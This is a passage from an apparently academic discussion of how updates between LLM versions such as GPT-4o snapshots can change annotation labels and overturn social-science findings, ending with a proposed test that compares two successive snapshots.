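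Successive versions are likely to differ less than unrelated models do, because a company probably reuses much of its training data and many of its methods. A new version is therefore likely to repeat some of the old one's mistakes. But post-training can change quickly, as it seems to have done when GPT-4 began to refuse opinion questions within three months. A new version that returns "neutral" more often could shift an estimate as much as a switch to another company's model. The 37 per cent from the political science papers and the 31 per cent from Baumann and colleagues are therefore poor estimates of how often a version update overturns a finding. The true rate is probably lower for neighbouring snapshots, but no study has measured it.

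The re-analyses may understate the danger in one respect, because they relabel every text with the new model, so all the labels in a given regression come from one source. Switching models partway through a study can create a false trend, even if the finding would survive complete relabelling. If Cunningham had used RoBERTa for speeches before 2000 and the more cautious GPT-4o mini for later ones, the parties might have seemed to move closer together at the switch.

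To test this directly, a researcher could label all the texts from a published study several times with each of two successive snapshots, using the same prompt, and rerun the regression on each set of labels. The repeated runs would show how much of the difference between snapshots comes from chance, and gold labels would show which snapshot is closer to the human standard. The August and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o are a suitable pair, but OpenAI plans to shut both down on 14 January 2027.
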